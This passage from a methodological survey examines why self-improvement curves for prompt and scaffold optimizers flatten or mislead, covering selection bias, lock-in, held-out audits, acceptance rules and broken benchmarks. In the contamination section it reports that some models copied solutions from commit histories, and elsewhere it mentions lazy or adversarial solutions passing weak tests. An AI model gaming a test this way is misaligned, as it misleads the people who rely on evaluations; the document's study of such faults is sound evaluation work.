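| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The clearest false gains were in the Banking77 loops with 16 items, where selection scores rose by 12.5 points but held-out accuracy did not improve.

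The two TREC rows show a false plateau. Loops with 16 selection items ended 6 to 10 points lower on held-out questions than loops with 256, although the model, starting prompt and number of rounds were the same. A team that had run only the small version might have concluded that the model could improve by at most 14 points. On GSM8K, the larger selection set brought no detectable benefit.

The false part of the gain follows the same curve as pure noise. In the loops with 16 items, the selection set overstated the incumbent's gain by an average of 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, the averages were 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7.

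Selection had few good candidates to choose from because most rewrites after the first round were harmful. On average, they lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and the task. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt was often much better, and on TREC 75 to 100% of first-round rewrites were improvements. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B improved its own one-sentence prompt, the first round produced 90 to 112% of the final held-out gain, and later changes added nothing on average. The plateau in those loops was real, at least for that proposer, and a selection score that kept rising would have hidden it.

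Hu and Tang also tested two widely used prompt optimizers, with Qwen3.5-4B as the solver and a larger Qwen model as the proposer. GEPA rewrites a prompt based on mistakes on small batches of training examples. It then returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and uses earlier scores to choose which to try next. The GEPA runs in the table had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and the MIPROv2 runs had 24 trials.

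| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, the validation score that a user sees during a GEPA run rose by 38.8 points on TREC, about twice the real gain of 19.2. The gains in GEPA's paper come from separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on them.

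The small validation set did not make GEPA's final prompts worse. Scoring a candidate on 16 items takes fewer answers than scoring it on 256, so GEPA could call its proposer about ten times as often, and the extra search apparently made up for the poorer selection. More search also makes it more likely that some candidate scores well by luck. In a second set of TREC runs with 16 validation items, the held-out gain was 17.5 points after 1,000 scored answers and 18.5 after 2,250. By then GEPA had collected 91 candidates, and the gain measured on the validation set was 45.0 points.

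MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same pool of instructions with both set sizes, so its results isolate the effect of selection better. On TREC, the larger set doubled the held-out gain. Three of the ten runs with 16 items returned the starting prompt because six to nine candidates had tied for the best score and MIPROv2 kept the first. The log of such a run shows no progress, even if one of the tied candidates is better than the starting prompt.

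### How a lucky incumbent holds the curve down

Selection can also flatten a curve through lock-in, where real improvements fail to beat an incumbent's lucky score. Suppose an incumbent truly solves half of all tasks but scored 37 out of 60, which is typical for the best of 20 equal candidates. A new candidate that truly solves 55% must get at least 38 right to replace it, and has about a 12% chance of doing so if its errors are independent of the incumbent's. If the incumbent had an accurate score of 30, the chance would be 74%.

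Now suppose one candidate in ten is 5 points better than the incumbent, like this one, and the other nine are just as good as the incumbent. Each of those nine has a 2.6% chance of beating 37 by luck. On average, the loop would go through about 28 candidates, or seven rounds of four, before the curve rose again. Even then, the new incumbent would be about twice as likely to be another lucky candidate as a better one.

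This assumes that a new candidate shares none of the incumbent's luck. Some of that luck may come from tasks that any reasonable rewrite would get right, in which case later candidates benefit from it too and the incumbent is easier to beat. How much lock-in matters therefore depends on how much error the candidates share, which Hu and Tang's model doesn't predict for reused tasks.

Their data do fit the mechanism. If an incumbent's score is too high, the measured gains of later candidates should be too low, which offsets part of the usual overstatement. In the loops with 16 items, changes accepted against an incumbent that had won on those same items overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model gives for fresh tasks. The overstatement was also below the model's figure with 64 items (1.9 against 3.7 points) and with 256 (0.5 against 1.1).

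It is harder to tell whether lock-in makes a loop reject real improvements. In some runs with 256 selection items, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on the held-out set. In the first round, 61% of candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set and 50% did so on the held-out set. In rounds 11 to 20, only 1.7% beat it on the selection set, but 16% still did on the held-out set. Almost all of these held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, which is one standard error of the held-out measurement. The share of candidates with larger held-out gains fell from 32% in the first round to 2.3% in rounds 11 to 20, close to the 1.7% that beat the incumbent on the selection set. The smaller gains may be real improvements that the loops missed, or they may be noise.

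Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in. To do that, an experiment would have to change only the incumbent's stored score, for example by replacing it with an accurate estimate from a large separate set, and then count how many more real improvements the loop accepts.

In one setting, with three seeds and 64 items, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in every round and scored the incumbent again, so that its old luck no longer counted. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with a reused set. The loops with new sets accepted about twice as many changes (33 against 16), and 39% of those changes were harmful, compared with 25% with the reused set. The comparison isn't clean, partly because the loops with new sets happened to produce fewer valid candidates per round.

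The system could plausibly get worse when most rewrites are harmful, because each new test set gives them another chance to score well by luck. If every rewrite were 2 points worse than the current version and one were accepted by luck in 40% of rounds, the loop would lose an average of 0.8 points per round while its log showed a gain at every change. A lucky stored score blocks most of these harmful changes, along with the good ones.

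*Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, by Arnold and Beyer, analyzes a simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps one solution, changes it at random and accepts the change if it scores better. When the algorithm never re-scored its current solution, it overvalued that solution and accepted fewer changes. It went through long periods of stagnation, but it still made better progress overall than when it did re-score.

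Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved a stronger result for a standard test problem. The search must turn a string of n random bits into all ones, and the score is the number of ones before the first zero. If noise flips one bit in half of all evaluations, a search that changes one bit at a time and keeps its stored scores still needs at most about 6n² steps. A search that re-scores its current solution every round becomes impractically slow at far lower noise levels, once the noise rate grows faster than (log n)/n². A stored score that is too high does little lasting harm here, because the search soon finds a solution that deserves that score.

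A prompt or scaffold may have no such solution within reach. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, the incumbent's measured gain was almost 14 points too high late in the run, and few if any later rewrites were truly that much better. While large improvements are still available, lock-in only delays progress. Once the remaining improvements are smaller than the amount by which luck inflated the incumbent's score, the curve can stay flat for the rest of the run even though the system could still improve.

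## Held-out evaluation and rules for accepting a change

When a loop uses a score to choose between changes, that score becomes too high. Experimenters can respond by measuring progress on tasks that are not used for any choice, which works well and takes few extra resources. They can also require stronger evidence before the loop accepts a change, but stricter rules have mostly worked less well than hoped and can themselves cause plateaus.

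### Splitting the tasks three ways

A self-improvement experiment requires separate sets of tasks for giving the proposer failures to learn from, scoring candidates to choose between them, and measuring the result without bias. Hu and Tang used 256 tasks for feedback, 16 to 256 for selection and 600 for measurement.

Items with different numbers can still have the same content. Hu and Tang later found 12 TREC questions whose exact text appeared both in the held-out set and among the remaining items. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out questions in any run, and removing all 12 barely changed the results. The risk is larger in agent benchmarks, because several tasks may come from one code repository. Putting all the tasks from a repository in the same set is safer.

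If an agent can read files, the experiment also needs to block its access to the test set. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve other agents' scaffolds. The coding agents studied logs from training tasks, and the winning version was chosen by validation score. The coding agents' tools blocked access to the test set, which the system used only twice per run, for the starting version and for the winner.

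Scoring two versions on held-out data shows the gain between them but not the curve. To get the curve without letting the held-out scores influence the search, an experimenter can save every version and score them all after the run. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, did this with an agent that improved a program over 15 sessions. The agent saved its code at the end of each session and saw only development scores. After the run, a separate scorer tested each saved program on data that had never been in the agent's workspace.

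Picking the highest point on such a curve can still mislead. Suppose 20 saved versions are equally good and solve about half of 200 held-out tasks. With the correlation of one half assumed earlier, the highest-scoring version will look almost 5 points better than it is. Liang and colleagues avoided this by using the final version's score as their main result.

### Auditing the reported gain

A finished run without a held-out curve needs only a small audit. The experimenter scores the starting and current versions on tasks the loop never used and reports the difference. Hu and Tang tested the accuracy of this audit on 151 runs with 16 selection items. They compared several estimates of each run's gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, and all errors are in points.

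| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own selection scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Selection scores, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

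Scoring two versions on 64 unused items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 the loop uses to score candidates. This removes the bias and cuts the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Shrinking the logged gains by the factor from the selection model needs no extra evaluations and also removes most of the average bias, but it overcorrects on TREC and undercorrects on the other two tasks, so it is unreliable for any one experiment.

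The last column shows that a small audit can be less accurate than the loop's own report. When the loop selects on 256 items, its report has a typical error of 4.7 points, lower than the typical error of an audit on 64 or 128 items. Those audits are unbiased, but they add more noise than the bias they remove.

An error of 5.7 points is also about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in the runs with 16 selection items. The errors in the table fit a variance of about 0.17 per item for the difference between two versions. The standard error of an audit on m items is then √(0.17/m), or 5.2 points for 64 items. The table's figure is slightly higher because the comparison score is noisy too. With 64 items, a measured gain of 6 points would be compatible with a true change anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 16.

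Narrowing that range to 4 points either way takes about 410 items. The earlier power formula gives about 530 items for detecting a true gain of 5 points 80% of the time, and about 1,480 for a gain of 3 points. An audit of 64 items can therefore expose a large false gain, but confirming a real gain of a few points takes several hundred items or more.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out score is unbiased as long as nobody has used the set to make a decision. If a team changes its proposer after a disappointing score and tests again on the same tasks, the next version depends partly on those tasks, and after enough rounds the held-out set becomes another selection set.

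*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing a held-out set can make chance results look real. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could be expected to predict more than 50% of the labels correctly. An analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored 63% on both sets. Each chance correlation was tiny, but the classifier combined 500 of them, and the analyst had already used the held-out set to select them.

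Thresholdout controls what an analyst learns from held-out data. For each question, it compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the full algorithm, which stops answering once its budget runs out.

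According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a set of n samples can support grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but only linearly if each question depends on earlier answers. Thresholdout makes the growth quadratic in the second case.

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler mechanism, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions in which teams submit many entries and see a public score each time. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, a team can see only about 20 improvements, however many entries it submits, so it learns little from small random differences. The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of entries under the usual leaderboard, but only with a power of the logarithm of that number under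 the Ladder.

These guarantees need far more data than most agent benchmarks have. Blum and Hardt's bound on the Ladder's error is proportional to (log k/n)^(1/3) for k entries and n items. Even without the constant factor, getting the bound down to 5 points for 80 entries takes about 35,000 items. Repeated use of a test set can also lead to overfitting much more slowly than in the worst case. When Blum and Hardt replayed the entries from a real competition, the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking didn't differ significantly from it. For a loop with a few hundred tasks, not using the held-out set for any decision is simpler and safer than either mechanism.

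Sometimes a team has a shortlist of candidates and only one pool of unused tasks, which must serve both to choose and to measure. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN for this case:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that the search can't add to it.
2. Split the pool of tasks in half at random. Use one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Score the weighted mix of candidates on the other half.
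4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.
5. Reweight the tasks at random many times to get a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the selection.

SIREN never uses the same task both to choose candidates and to measure them within a split. In tests on math and law questions, its average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. But the true value in those tests was calculated with SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. At the default setting, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only 11% more weight, so SIREN reports something close to the shortlist's average. A team that plans to deploy the best candidate wants that candidate's score instead.

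The team can pick one winner in each split, but this makes the confidence intervals less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, these intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7 to 96.0% for intervals that used smooth weights.

### Five acceptance rules applied to one candidate

Acceptance rules are meant to prevent false gains inside the loop. In this invented example, a loop tests a candidate and the incumbent on the same 64 tasks. Only the candidate solves 10 of them, only the incumbent solves 4, and both get the same result on the other 50. The measured gain is 6 tasks, or 9.4 percentage points.

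**Keep if better** accepts any positive gain, so it accepts this candidate.

**McNemar's test**, like the earlier sign test, treats the 14 disagreements as coin tosses. A fair coin gives 10 or more heads in 14 tosses 9% of the time. The usual limit is 5%, so the candidate fails. A split of 11 to 3 would have passed.

**Select-then-confirm** splits the selection set in two. The loop picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The loop would reject a candidate that won 7 to 1 on the first half but tied 3 to 3 on the second.

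**A Bayesian threshold** takes into account how good rewrites usually are. In the notation of the selection model, μ is the average true gain of a rewrite and s is the standard deviation of those gains. If e is the standard error of the measured gain and the errors of different candidates are independent, the loop should accept the best candidate when:

measured gain > −μe²/s²

With μ at −9 points, s at 7 and e at 5.7, the threshold is 6.0 points, so the loop accepts the rewrite, which had a measured gain of 9.4 points. The expected true gain is only about 2 points, because a typical rewrite is harmful and some of the measured gain is luck. The threshold would be about 24 points with 16 tasks and 1.5 with 256. This rule is difficult to apply because μ and s have to come from a pilot run that scores many candidates on a large set.

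**PACE**, ZayxShawn's method, works like a series of bets. The loop starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the tasks one at a time, skipping those on which the versions agree. It multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 when only the incumbent does, and it accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the average multiplier is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. In the example, the wealth ends at 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5⁴, or about 3.6, and the loop rejects the candidate unless nearly all of its wins happen to come before its losses.

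| Rule | Requirement | Result in the example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | Gain above 0 | 9.4 points | Accept |
| McNemar's test | p at most 0.05 | p = 0.09 | Reject |
| Select-then-confirm | A win on the second half too | 3 to 3 | Reject |
| Bayesian threshold | Gain above 6.0 points | 9.4 points | Accept |
| PACE | Wealth of 20 | 3.6 | Reject |

Unlike McNemar's test, PACE lets the loop check the result after every task and stop early without raising the error rate. Its guarantee covers only one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 80 useless candidates could still accept four of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that both tests' guarantees also fail if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses its tasks from round to round, and most loops do both.

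### What the rules achieve over whole runs

ZayxShawn tested PACE by planting a harmful instruction in the starting prompt. Removing it raised accuracy on math problems by 57 points for one Qwen model and 74 for a larger one. The keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate questions. In every run, PACE accepted the removal of the harmful instruction and no other change, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better.

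On the smaller model, PACE and keep-if-better reached the same final accuracy. On the larger one, the average gain was 74 points with PACE and 54 with keep-if-better, but the difference was within the variation between the five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE.

Large improvements are easy to recognize. When ZayxShawn deliberately used a weaker instruction that left about 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained the full 18, although 17% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted were harmful. ZayxShawn advises against PACE when improvements are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

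Hu and Tang compared the rules on more typical rewrites. They first tested single decisions, drawing new selection items each time. With 16 items, keep-if-better lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian threshold raised it by 0.28, select-then-confirm and McNemar's test by 0.06 each, and PACE by 0.02. A perfect judge would have raised it by 1.40. The Bayesian threshold did better mainly because it accepted a candidate in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for keep-if-better. More than half of the changes the Bayesian threshold accepted were still harmful.

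This advantage disappeared over whole runs. The table shows the held-out gains in points from the pre-registered experiment, which used 16 selection items and eight runs per cell.

| Model and task | Keep if better | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
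| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Changes accepted in all 32 runs | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |

None of the rules reliably beat keep-if-better. Averaged over the four settings, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points lower (p = 0.06) and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower (p = 0.19). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 3.2 points from the Bayesian threshold, so it could have missed a smaller one.

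PACE was not among these rules, but Hu and Tang tried a variant of it with adjustable bets in smaller exploratory runs on TREC. With 16 items, the variant accepted no changes in three runs. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points from 3 accepted changes, while keep-if-better gained 17.8 points from 13.

Lock-in may explain why better single decisions did not lead to better runs. An incumbent with a lucky score already makes the keep-if-better rule stricter, and a formal threshold makes it stricter still. The single-decision test drew new items every time, so it had no lucky incumbents.

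### How a strict rule flattens a curve

McNemar's test accepted three changes in 32 runs, so the prompt never changed in at least 29 of them, and their curves would be flat. On TREC, the keep-if-better rule gained about 14 points with the same models, starting prompts and selection items, so the flat curves there were due to McNemar's test.

To pass McNemar's test at the 5% level, a candidate needs at least five wins, even with no losses. With 16 tasks, that is a measured gain of 31 percentage points. PACE needs at least eight wins, or 50 points. A rewrite that fixes a fifth of all tasks and breaks none would be an excellent result, but with 16 tasks it would pass McNemar's test only about 20% of the time and PACE less than 1% of the time. With 64 tasks, either test would accept it more than 90% of the time.

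To detect this problem, the experimenter has to check the rejected candidates. A held-out curve of the incumbent can't reveal it, because the incumbent stays the same throughout the flat stretch. If any rejected candidates scored higher than the incumbent but failed the acceptance test, the experimenter can score the best few and the incumbent on unused tasks. If one of the candidates is clearly better, the loop had found an improvement and rejected it. The experimenter should then measure the size of the gain on a second set of unused tasks, because picking the best of a few candidates inflates its score again.

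Under a keep-if-better rule, no rejected candidate scored higher on the selection set than the incumbent at the time. Some rejected candidates may still be better than an incumbent whose score was high by luck, but finding them means re-scoring candidates that looked worse. A team that reports a plateau should state the acceptance rule, the size of the selection set and the number of changes accepted.

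### Re-scoring the promising candidates

Scoring candidates repeatedly can improve selection without a stricter threshold. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) demonstrated this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. They compared three methods of finding a scaffold for the small model GPT-4.1-nano, which each scaffold could call up to ten times per question. Two of the methods, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, use language models to revise code repeatedly. The third asked a model for 50 independent scaffolds and kept the best one.

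The searches chose scaffolds by their scores on the 2024 questions, with three attempts per question, and the 2025 questions served as the test. All three chosen scaffolds did worse on the test than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two years, while the majority votes' accuracy fell by about 5%. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but that would affect both methods.

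When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen scaffolds with ten attempts per question, the scaffolds' scores on the 2024 questions also fell, because the searches had selected them largely for lucky scores. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared as well, with a random run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beating a random run of independent sampling's scaffold 49% of the time.

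Scoring every candidate more often would fix the problem but take too much compute. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which gives every candidate a small first test and re-scores only the most promising ones. With 50 scaffolds and 90 attempts each, the first stage takes 4,500 attempts. Re-scoring the top ten with 300 attempts each takes another 3,000. The total of 7,500 is half the 15,000 needed to give all 50 scaffolds 300 attempts each.

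The second stage should score the finalists only on new attempts, because including their first-stage scores would bring back some of the luck that helped them qualify. Picking the best finalist still inflates its score, so the final reported score should come from another set of attempts.

Gideoni and colleagues suggest using at least 300 attempts for a final result, which is ten passes through the 30 questions, but 30 questions are still a small sample of mathematics problems.

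They also switched to comparing the finalists by probability of dominance, which is the chance that a randomly picked run of one scaffold scores higher than a randomly picked run of every other finalist, with ties sharing the credit. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher mean, 20.8%, but the first scores higher in 90% of the comparisons.

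With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the test and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the cascade from that of the new criterion, the probability of dominance. A cascade reduces noise, while the criterion favours scaffolds that usually win, even if their average is lower. A plateau is a claim about average performance, so mean scores from repeated runs are better evidence for it.

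## Checking whether the test has room left and scores correctly

A curve can also flatten because the system already passes nearly every task it can pass. The scores may be wrong because some tasks are broken or the scorer accepts work that doesn't solve the problem. A team can find most of these faults in its existing logs, and checking them costs much less than running a longer search.

### How a nearly full test compresses progress

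Suppose a system scores 90% on a test where 5% of the tasks are unscorable because no valid answer can pass them. The highest valid score is 95%, so a better system could gain at most 5 points. Correcting half of the fixable failures would be a large improvement but would add only 2.5 points. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 2.1 points for a single score and, by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, also for the gain. Detecting the gain 80% of the time would take about 1,120 tasks.

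The table shows a hypothetical system that starts at 50% on the same test and fixes half of its remaining fixable failures each round.

| Round | Fixable failures left (% of tasks) | Score (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error, 200 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | – | 3.5 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 72.5 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 89.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 92.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
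| 5 | 1.4 | 93.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The system fixes the same share of its remaining fixable failures each round, but by round 5 the gain is smaller than the standard error. Plotting the fixable failures on a logarithmic scale would turn this curve into a straight line. This requires a good estimate of the highest valid score, because a one-point error in that estimate would change the last value from 1.4 to 0.4 or 2.4.

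Pass/fail scoring can hide progress too. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Minxuan Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of the apparent saturation came from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, the ten best systems have different contest scores but tie when they are compared only with the median human. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests don't check. Hu argues that raising the pass mark only moves the problem, and recommends graded credit instead. If a task has a natural measure such as speed or cost, a team can plot it next to the pass rate.

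### Tasks that every version passes or fails

A table with a row for each task and a column for each version of the system is a simple way to find the remaining headroom. In an invented run with 200 tasks, every version passes 120 tasks, every version fails 30, and the results vary on the other 50, so any difference in score between versions comes from those 50.

Dropping the 120 easy tasks would make each gain larger in percentage points but not more statistically significant, because the numbers of wins and losses would stay the same. It would still save money that the team could spend on harder tasks. The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks for this reason in version 4.0. It counts a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation of every model family solves it in all five attempts. Five passes from a single solver are weaker evidence, since a solver with a 90% success rate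 gets them 59% of the time.

The 30 tasks that every version fails may be too hard for the solver, or they may be broken. The easiest check is to run each task's reference solution, which should pass. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 programming tasks that went through this check before release. The reference solution had to score 1.0, while the untouched code and a change with no effect had to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions that the grader must classify correctly.

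A passing reference solution shows that the tests accept one answer, but they may still reject other correct ones. A pass by a stronger model is useful further evidence if someone checks how the model passed.

### Broken environments and wrong answer keys

In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench (2026) team released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In nine tasks, outside software or web resources had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In one, the instructions called for a PostgreSQL query but the tests required Spark SQL. After the repairs, at least one model had solved every task.

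*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the original and repaired versions. The original version therefore still worked for comparing agents, but it was a poor guide to how much room they had left to improve.

A repair to the test in the middle of an experiment would also look like a sudden improvement. To prevent this, Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old scores have to be redone. When the first number changes, the old runs have to be repeated. When the second changes, regrading the saved work is enough, and when only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

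Broken tasks can also misdirect the search. In a Carnegie Mellon thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu (2026) studied agents that add lessons to a written playbook as they work through a series of tasks. On Toolathlon, a varied benchmark of tool use, these agents did not consistently outperform agents without a playbook. To investigate why, Hu built an automated audit of the benchmark's internal files and the agents' logs for 74 frequently failed tasks.

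All 74 reports described problems with the benchmark, and 35 also described mistakes by the agent. Hu selected these tasks because agents often failed them, so the result is not an overall defect rate for Toolathlon. Because the audit flagged every task it examined, it is also hard to tell how often it would flag a sound one. Running the same audit on tasks that agents usually pass would help measure this. Still, an agent that treats a faulty test as its own mistake may write down a useless or harmful lesson.

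Coding benchmarks use tests to decide whether a solution is correct. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug fixes and other changes from open-source Python projects. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers review the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

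About a third of the 138 problems had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the instructions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the instructions.

The flawed problems make up 82 of the 500 tasks. If no system could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a system at 80.9% could improve by less than 3 points instead of 19. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from its training data.

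### Contamination and the state of coding benchmarks

Contamination means that a model was trained on test material. To check for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each SWE-bench Verified problem and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reproduced details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID.

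In a self-optimization loop, the solver's weights stay fixed, so contamination usually raises the starting score and leaves less room for improvement. It can also create false gains if a new prompt helps the solver recall a fix, or if the proposer remembers one and writes it into the scaffold. Comparing the gain on public tasks with the gain on private or newly written ones can reveal these false gains if the two sets are similarly difficult.

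Agents can also find a test's answers while they work on it. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The team running an experiment therefore has to read the logs of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later in the year. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and a review by software engineers found 249. The company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

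Systems can pass some broken tasks, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% is an unreliable way to calculate the highest possible score. The best system scored 80.3%. Even if it solved every sound task, at least 8 points of that score came from broken tasks by one count, and at least 14 by the other. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. On others, a model may guess or remember the hidden requirement.

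Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score works well for a self-improvement curve, because the team can recalculate every point from saved results. If the curve is flat across the full test but still rising on the sound tasks, the broken tasks kept the progress from showing in the full score.

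| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score in the cited source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80.9% (February 2026) | OpenAI no longer reports it |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 80.3% | OpenAI no longer recommends it |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 87.4% (September 2026) | Archived |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | 34.4% (at release) | Version 4.0 replaced it |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 67.3% (November 2026) | 24 tasks public, 76 private |

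The figure for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench comes from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard. Halving the remaining failures would add 6.3 points, but one pass through the 89 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it would fail to detect that gain more than half the time. The Terminal-Bench team made room for improvement again in version 3.0 by writing 74 new tasks. Version 4.0, released in August 2026, kept 66 of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page. The team removed two tasks because their solutions were public, along with the two saturated tasks and four others.

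### Headroom that no scaffold change can reach

A self-optimization loop can have no room to improve even when the test still has many valid, unsolved tasks. If the solver lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability for those tasks, better prompts and tools may not help. Wang and colleagues suggested this as one explanation for their flat results on Terminal-Bench.

Buchanan and colleagues found that, under a time limit, using the same OpenAI model with a different scaffold lowered accuracy on that benchmark by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap. A loop might therefore gain many points by making a slow agent faster, but few if the agent already has enough time. Version 4.0 allows eight hours per task, so it probably leaves less room for such gains.

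The simplest check is to run several very different scaffolds with the same solver. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for scaffold improvement and compares a minimal starting scaffold with human-built ones. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solver, and the last column gives the best result among nine models that rewrote the scaffold.

| Type of task | Starting scaffold | Human-built scaffold | Best model-written scaffold |
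|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Office | 38.4 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
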